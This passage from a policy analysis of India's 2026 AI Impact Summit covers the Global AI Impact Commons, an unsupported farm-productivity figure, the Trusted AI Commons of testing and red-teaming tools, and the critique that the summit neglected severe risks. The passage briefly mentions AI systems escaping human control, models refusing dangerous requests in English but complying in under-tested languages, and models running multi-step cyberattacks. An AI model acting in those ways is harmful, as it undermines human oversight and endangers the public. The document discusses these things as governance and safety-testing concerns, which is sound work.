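These usage figures show real demand. They don't show how many farmers called, since one person may call many times, perhaps because the first answer was wrong. They also don't show how many callers solved their problem. Better evidence would be the share of missing payments that officials released after a call, compared with the share for farmers who used an office or an ordinary helpline. The Bureau gives no such figures for the chatbot or for BHASHINI.

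A chatbot that answered every question correctly in any language would still leave out tenant farmers who own no land, because they don't qualify for the payments. IHRB warns of a more serious risk, that algorithms may wrongly exclude people from welfare. A government that measures only the number of queries would miss both problems.

### Why did "inclusion" become "access"?

The declaration's change of wording goes beyond the heading of this group's passage. Singh et al. describe the declaration as centred on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical" governance, but neither "inclusive" nor "inclusion" appears in the text that the Embassy of India, Belgrade reproduces. The governments write about helping "all sections of society" and enabling individuals to reach knowledge, services and opportunities, without mentioning language, disability or gender.

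Access is a weaker standard than inclusion. A farmer has access to a chatbot if she can call it, but she is included only if it understands her dialect and gives an answer she can use. The word "access" also suits governments that want to export AI, and the passage mentions access to "cross-border AI solutions".

There seems to be no public explanation for the change. Like the loss of the climate terms, it may reflect a wish to win over the United States, because "inclusive" was also in the title of the Paris statement.

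### The gap between a pilot and wide use

The Economic Growth and Social Good group worked on a common failure in public technology. A tool does well in a trial, the trial ends, and nobody adopts it more widely. In the group's brief, IndiaAI called this the "pilot-to-scale" gap and gave several reasons for it:

- **Resources and capacity.** A trial can rely on a grant and a few enthusiastic staff, but a national service needs a permanent budget and trained people everywhere.
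- **Scattered knowledge.** One government may not know that another has already solved the same problem.
- **Interoperability.** The tool may not work with the records and software that other offices use.
- **Incentives.** The official who would have to pay for a tool may gain nothing from it, and a company may earn more by starting a new pilot elsewhere.

The summit's remedy was the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects that have delivered results. In the declaration, governments took note of it as a practical platform for adopting and scaling up successful uses of AI.

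The idea resembles NITI Aayog's domestic repository of more than 200 technology projects. Each entry in that repository covers the problem, the technology, the partners, the measured outcome and how others could replicate the project. Debjani Ghosh, who co-chaired the working group for India, is the chief architect of NITI Aayog's hub for new technologies. India therefore seems to have opened a format it already used at home to other countries.

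Every entry in the Commons records a project's outcomes, partners and measures of impact, as well as the money, staff and technology it needs. This standard format makes projects easier to compare. Singh et al. give the example of Adalat AI, which Indian courts use. According to its entry, the system needs only modest resources and might suit African countries that share India's common-law tradition. This is a good example of knowledge crossing a border, though African courts are so far only piloting the system.

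The Commons was online by the time Singh et al. wrote about it in 2026. They warn that it needs a permanent institution, stable funding and regular updates. Kavita Bhatia of the IndiaAI Mission told Dua and Kumar that the organisers were also considering a framework to recognise applications with proven benefits. Such a framework could be valuable if it set a clear standard of proof.

### What would an education ministry learn from it?

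A ministry that wants a proven AI tool for its primary schools could use the Commons to answer some of its questions much better than others.

| The ministry's question | What a case study in the Commons offers |
|---|---|
| What does the tool do, and who has used it? | A description, with the partner institutions |
| What would we need to run it? | The money, staff and technology behind the original project |
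| Did pupils learn more? | A reported outcome, but not necessarily a fair comparison |
| Would it work in our language and curriculum? | Notes on adapting the tool, but no test in the ministry's own schools |
| Where have similar tools failed? | Little or nothing, because the collection consists of successes |

The question about learning matters most. Suppose a case study reports that test scores rose by 10 points in a year in schools with the tool. If scores rose by 8 points in similar schools without it, the tool added about 2. Singh et al. describe the entries as proof of impact but mention no requirement for a comparison group or an outside evaluation.

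The ministry also has to check which outcome a project measured. At a panel in Kolkata before the summit, speakers discussed AI that reduces teachers' paperwork and supports different kinds of pupils. Saving teachers an hour a day is a benefit, but it doesn't show that pupils read better.

Singh et al. want the Commons to include "failure stories" about projects that missed their aims, harmed users or closed, because leaving out failures makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten countries try similar tools and two succeed, a ministry that reads only about those two may think such tools usually succeed. Failure stories would probably improve the collection more than another hundred successes, but companies and governments have little reason to submit them.

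The ministry could still use the Commons to draw up a shortlist and find people to call. Before buying anything nationally, it could introduce the tool in a randomly chosen half of a group of schools and compare them with the rest after a year. The Commons mainly addresses scattered knowledge, so the ministry would still have to find the budget, train teachers and connect the tool to its existing systems.

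### The claim about farm productivity

In its briefing before the summit, the government's Press Information Bureau wrote that AI advice was improving farmers' sowing decisions, yields and use of inputs. It added that some state-level projects, such as those in Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra, were reporting productivity gains of "up to 30–50%".

The Bureau published no study with this claim and described no research design or comparison group. It also didn't specify the crops, seasons or number of farmers. The briefing ends with a list of references but doesn't link any of them to the figure.

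"Up to" also means the figure describes the best results, so the average gain could be much smaller. "Productivity" could mean harvest per hectare, the farmer's income or output per unit of fertiliser.

A comparison group could change the result a great deal. Suppose farmers who use an advisory app harvest 1,000 kg per hectare one year and 1,400 kg the next, a rise of 40%. If good rain raised their neighbours' yields from 1,000 to 1,300 kg without the app, the app's users did only about 8% better than their neighbours. Even that might overstate the app's effect, because farmers who try a new app may already have better irrigation or more money for seed.

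The claim may still be true, since advice on when to sow could plausibly help a lot where rain is unreliable. But the published figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI, so other governments shouldn't base their spending plans on it.

In the 2026–27 budget, India's government proposed Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual AI platform that would give farmers advice specific to their location. If the government introduces the platform in some districts before others, and chooses the early ones at random, it could estimate the platform's effect by comparing harvests in the two groups over the same season.

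## Did the Safe and Trusted AI group keep safety on the agenda?

The Safe and Trusted AI group kept one part of safety on the agenda: testing whether AI systems work properly before people rely on them. It planned a shared repository of testing tools, the Trusted AI Commons, and wrote a guidance note on AI governance. Twenty-two countries endorsed each. But the word "safety" doesn't appear in the governments' declaration, and the AI companies' separate commitments don't cover dangerous capabilities.

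### How the AI Safety Commons became the Trusted AI Commons

Balaraman Ravindran chaired the group with Brazil and Japan. Only a few countries already have the technical tools to govern AI, and the group aimed to give them to the rest.

When the group met in Chennai in December 2025, members discussed the repository as an "AI Safety Commons". The agenda, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists datasets and benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols as possible contents for the repository. The organisers chose Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, to give the keynote on it. Leading AI companies fund MLCommons to maintain shared tests for AI models, so the idea had a working precedent.

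By the summit the organisers had dropped "Safety" from the name, but the planned contents had changed little. Varsha Radhakrishnan of the Centre for Public Policy Research, an Indian think tank, gives a detailed account of the framework. The Commons would offer:

- **Benchmarks and evaluation tools**, which are standard tests for comparing systems
- **Red-teaming frameworks**, for deliberately trying to make a system misbehave
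- **Auditing instruments**, for checking a system against set criteria
- **Bias-mitigation methods**, for reducing unfair differences in how a system treats people

Radhakrishnan's example is a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check an AI system for public procurement. If the system scores bids for contracts, officials could take a fairness test from the Commons and give the system 1,000 pairs of bids that differ only in the bidder's home region. A fair system would give both bids in a pair the same score. If the scores differ in 200 pairs and the firm from the capital scores higher in 180 of them, the officials have found a bias before any company loses a contract because of it.

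The design is "federated", which normally means that a repository links collections run by different organisations instead of moving them to one place. India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and contributors would volunteer. Countries could use whatever suited them without changing their laws. The 22 countries that endorsed the Commons include Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, also endorsed it.

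### Is the Commons running?

Ravindran said in June 2026 that the Commons had not yet launched, though his team had begun to gather resources and expected to announce it soon (Singh and Ravindran). The framework document is on IndiaAI's list of outcomes, but it is unclear whether the repository itself had opened by December.

The Commons' main weakness is funding. Ravindran said it had not received enough for development work, so at first it can only collect and publicise what others have already built. That can help a country find an existing test, but not one that nobody has written yet, such as a check on medical advice in a language with little digital text. Ravindran hopes that the Commons will expose such gaps and that researchers will then fill them, but their work would also need funding.

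The most practical progress has come through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. At the summit it joined Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral, the UK AI Security Institute and others in asking developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026. The organisers promised to feature selected tools in the catalogue and use the submissions to shape the Commons. According to Ravindran, the OECD has also agreed to highlight the Commons' resources in its repositories. The co-chairs of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, included a contribution to the Commons in their summary of work (OECD (2026)).

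This arrangement could keep the Commons from duplicating the OECD's established catalogue. But it makes the Commons' contribution harder to identify, unless the Commons adds tests for the languages and conditions that the catalogue covers poorly.

### A guidance note that prescribes nothing

The group's other deliverable, the Guidance Note on AI Governance, sets out issues that a national AI policy should address. Ravindran said these include regulation and what he calls enablement, such as building skills and providing computing power. Kulkarni calls the note a flexible framework for accountable AI and stronger institutions. Ravindran rejects that label because no country could adopt the note as its policy.

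He left the answers open because countries differ too much for one policy to suit them all, and because almost none of the 22 endorsers would have supported a prescriptive text. The endorsements therefore show agreement about which questions matter. A government that bans a particular use of AI and one that leaves it to the market could both follow the note, provided each had considered the issue.

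This result is modest, but it may still help a ministry that has never written an AI policy. A checklist can stop officials from buying a system before they have decided who will handle complaints about it. Ravindran also pointed out that the note drew heavily on people in the Global South and that AI companies did not write it.

### India's guidelines and its AI Safety Institute

The guidance note drew on the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY (2025) launched in November 2025 with "Do No Harm" as their core principle. Ravindran now describes the guidelines as one example of how a country could turn the note's general issues into a national approach.

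The guidelines have seven principles, also called sutras but separate from the summit's three. They cover trust, people, innovation, fairness, accountability, understandable systems, and safety with resilience and sustainability. Under the innovation principle, which has the clearest practical meaning, India should prefer responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint", other things being equal.

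*India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary issued by the government's Press Information Bureau just before the summit, reports that Ravindran's drafting committee found that existing laws could deal with many AI risks. The committee recommended reviewing the gaps and then amending the laws where necessary. It also proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, risk assessments based on harms in India, and mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors to reduce the risk of losing control over AI systems.

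Critics accuse the summit of neglecting severe risks, including loss of control. India's domestic guidelines mention loss of control, but the declaration India negotiated with other governments does not.

Three bodies would carry out much of this plan. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy, with advice from an expert committee. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the guidelines say should receive adequate resources, would do research, develop draft standards and testing methods, advise regulators and work with foreign institutes. India was still setting up the governance group and the institute when the summit took place, according to Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026). The main institutions in the model India was offering other countries therefore had no track record yet.

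### What did the AI companies promise?

Thirteen developers of advanced AI models signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are separate from the working group's documents. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Singh et al. add Amazon. Ravindran said two companies, which he didn't name, declined to sign, and he felt this had sidetracked the process.

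The companies made two voluntary promises:

- **Usage data.** They will publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity.
- **Languages and cultures.** They will strengthen tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and local settings, and help to develop the datasets and benchmarks for this.

Ravindran counts the usage data as a safety measure. He doesn't think AI is ready to act independently, so he would want to know where employers were handing whole jobs to it. Aggregated data could help if companies distinguish people who use AI for advice from those who let it complete the work. The data would reveal little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

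The commitment to test in more languages could matter more for safety than its wording suggests, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in a language its developers hardly tested. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the commitment in terms of effectiveness. The commitment also leaves companies free to choose their tools and methods. One company might test the accuracy of answers in Tamil while another tests translation quality, and a government could not compare the results.

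According to Kulkarni, the companies have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to publish their usage statistics. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which is itself voluntary. It is unclear whether any company had reported on these promises by December 2026.

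The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and said he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. The New Delhi commitments contain no promise comparable to the one made at Bletchley Park in 2023, when governments and companies agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release.

### The evidence that the summit neglected severe risks

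According to TIME, the summit series began as a way for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Critics argue that New Delhi abandoned that purpose, and the declaration's wording supports them. Singh et al. count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Shorter texts usually contain fewer references, but length can't explain why a declaration with a whole passage on trustworthy AI never uses the word "safety". It also omits "risk" and "harm".

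The group's heading in the declaration had become "Secure and Trusted AI" at least nine days before the leaders met, so the change was not a last-minute concession. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated on 10 February, already has the new heading and the same passage below it as the final version. So does the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), dated 13 February. The first of these drafts is marked "revised", so negotiators may have changed the heading in an earlier round.

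The word "secure" in the New Delhi heading was easier to accept for Britain and the United States, which had both refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain had complained that the statement did too little about national security, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States removed "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025.

The new word, "security", covers some severe risks. Singh et al. note that national institutes now test models for cybersecurity and biological threats as matters of security. The word is a poor fit for other dangers, including an AI system that escapes human control without any attacker.

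The declaration's heading is also too narrow for much of the group's own work. In its description of the summit session on testing tools, the OECD gives the example of a system that offers biased medical advice, which is unsafe to use even though nobody has hacked it. The Commons, the project that the heading introduces, is meant to help governments find this kind of fault.

The companies' commitments also support the critics' case. TIME's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) observed that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, complained about the lack of a meaningful declaration, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026).

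American policy limited what any host could have achieved. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit that his country would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States had also declined to back the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That refusal is evidence about US policy rather than the quality of the group's work, and it suggests that a declaration with strong language on severe risks would have lost the American endorsement. India chose to have more signatories, and critics can reasonably argue that it gave up too much for a non-binding text.

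### Was existential risk the wrong place to start?

Ravindran rejects the idea that the summit neglected safety. He argues that it would have been wrong to open with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk" in countries where AI could improve basic health care, schooling and government services. In his view, governments there first need to get useful systems working, and can decide on safeguards as they introduce them. He considers trust a broader aim than safety, because it also requires that people can see a system is safe.

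He is right that delay does harm. If a reliable diagnostic tool could reach a district without doctors this year, waiting five years would hurt patients there. Safety also means something different in such a district, since a nurse working alone in a clinic may miss a fault that a specialist in a well-staffed hospital would catch.

But the argument depends heavily on the risk being 0.0001%, or one in a million, and he gave no basis for that figure. If the true risk were 1%, poor countries would have as much reason as rich ones to discuss it first, because an existential catastrophe would destroy their clinics and schools as well.

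Severe risks and basic services are also more connected than the argument implies. By June, Ravindran and his interviewer were discussing AI models that could find software flaws and carry out multi-step attacks without human help. Ravindran had not expected this so soon, but he thought defenders could use the same models to repair their systems, and that automatic checks would become a normal part of software testing. In the meantime, hospitals and payment networks that run on old software are exposed, and many poorer countries have few people who can fix it.

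Ravindran acknowledged that India depends on foreign models for this kind of defence and that two countries control the most capable ones. He suggested that India use its large market as leverage and try to join those two countries, but said he had no good answer on fair access. This dependence gives countries with basic needs a practical reason to want severe risks on the agenda. They have little influence over the models that create the danger, and a summit is one of the few places where they can question the governments that have it.

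Ravindran argued that safety had not disappeared, estimating that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie's summary of the interview gives the figure as 60% on safety, trust and cross-border collaboration. This is a large difference because it leaves out access, the main theme of the whole summit. With more than 500 sessions, 60% would be over 300. If only a third of those were about safety, its share of all sessions would be 20%.

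He offered the figure as an impression rather than a count. A proper test would classify every session by its main subject and separate ordinary faults, such as biased advice, from severe risks, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. Even a high share would only show what people discussed, and would not make up for the words missing from the declaration.

His best evidence is what the summit produced. The Commons and the note are concrete, and their endorsers include countries that had little part in earlier AI safety discussions. The summit also produced a document on AI and child safety. These outputs show that New Delhi did not ignore safety altogether, but they do not rebut the narrower criticism that it did little about the most capable models.

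### Why tools are not enough

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* supports wider access to testing tools but argues that countries also need "assurance", a whole system for checking whether AI is trustworthy and telling others the result. It compares this to buying a new house, where buyers rely on building codes, licensed contractors and approved materials and would get little comfort from a tape measure alone.

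Besides the fairness test, the officials in the procurement example would need permission from the supplier to examine the system, someone who knows how to run the test and interpret the scores, and a regulator or court that can stop the purchase if the system fails. Partnership on AI says that auditors lack clear qualifications and oversight even in rich countries, and that companies have too little incentive to give them access. Developing countries face further obstacles, including the cost of testing, the number of languages and fear of a diplomatic backlash.

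The Commons supplies the tools and the note may prompt governments to build the institutions, but neither pays for auditors or requires companies to open their systems. India's AI Safety Institute could fill part of this gap in India if it has enough staff and access. Many smaller countries have no such institute and might do better to share a regional team of testers than to each train their own.

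Partnership on AI also wants civil society to help negotiate official documents, not just speak on panels. Affected people often notice faults that a standard test misses, such as a welfare system that rejects a common local spelling of a name. Two newer efforts could bring in some of that knowledge. Research institutes and civil society organisations launched the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. Ravindran helped set it up, and it has the IndiaAI Mission's blessing but no government backing. The Global Network Initiative has planned a Safe & Trusted AI working group of governments, companies, academics and civil society, to meet monthly from October 2026 to June 2027. Its volunteer members can propose policies but cannot require a government or company to adopt them.
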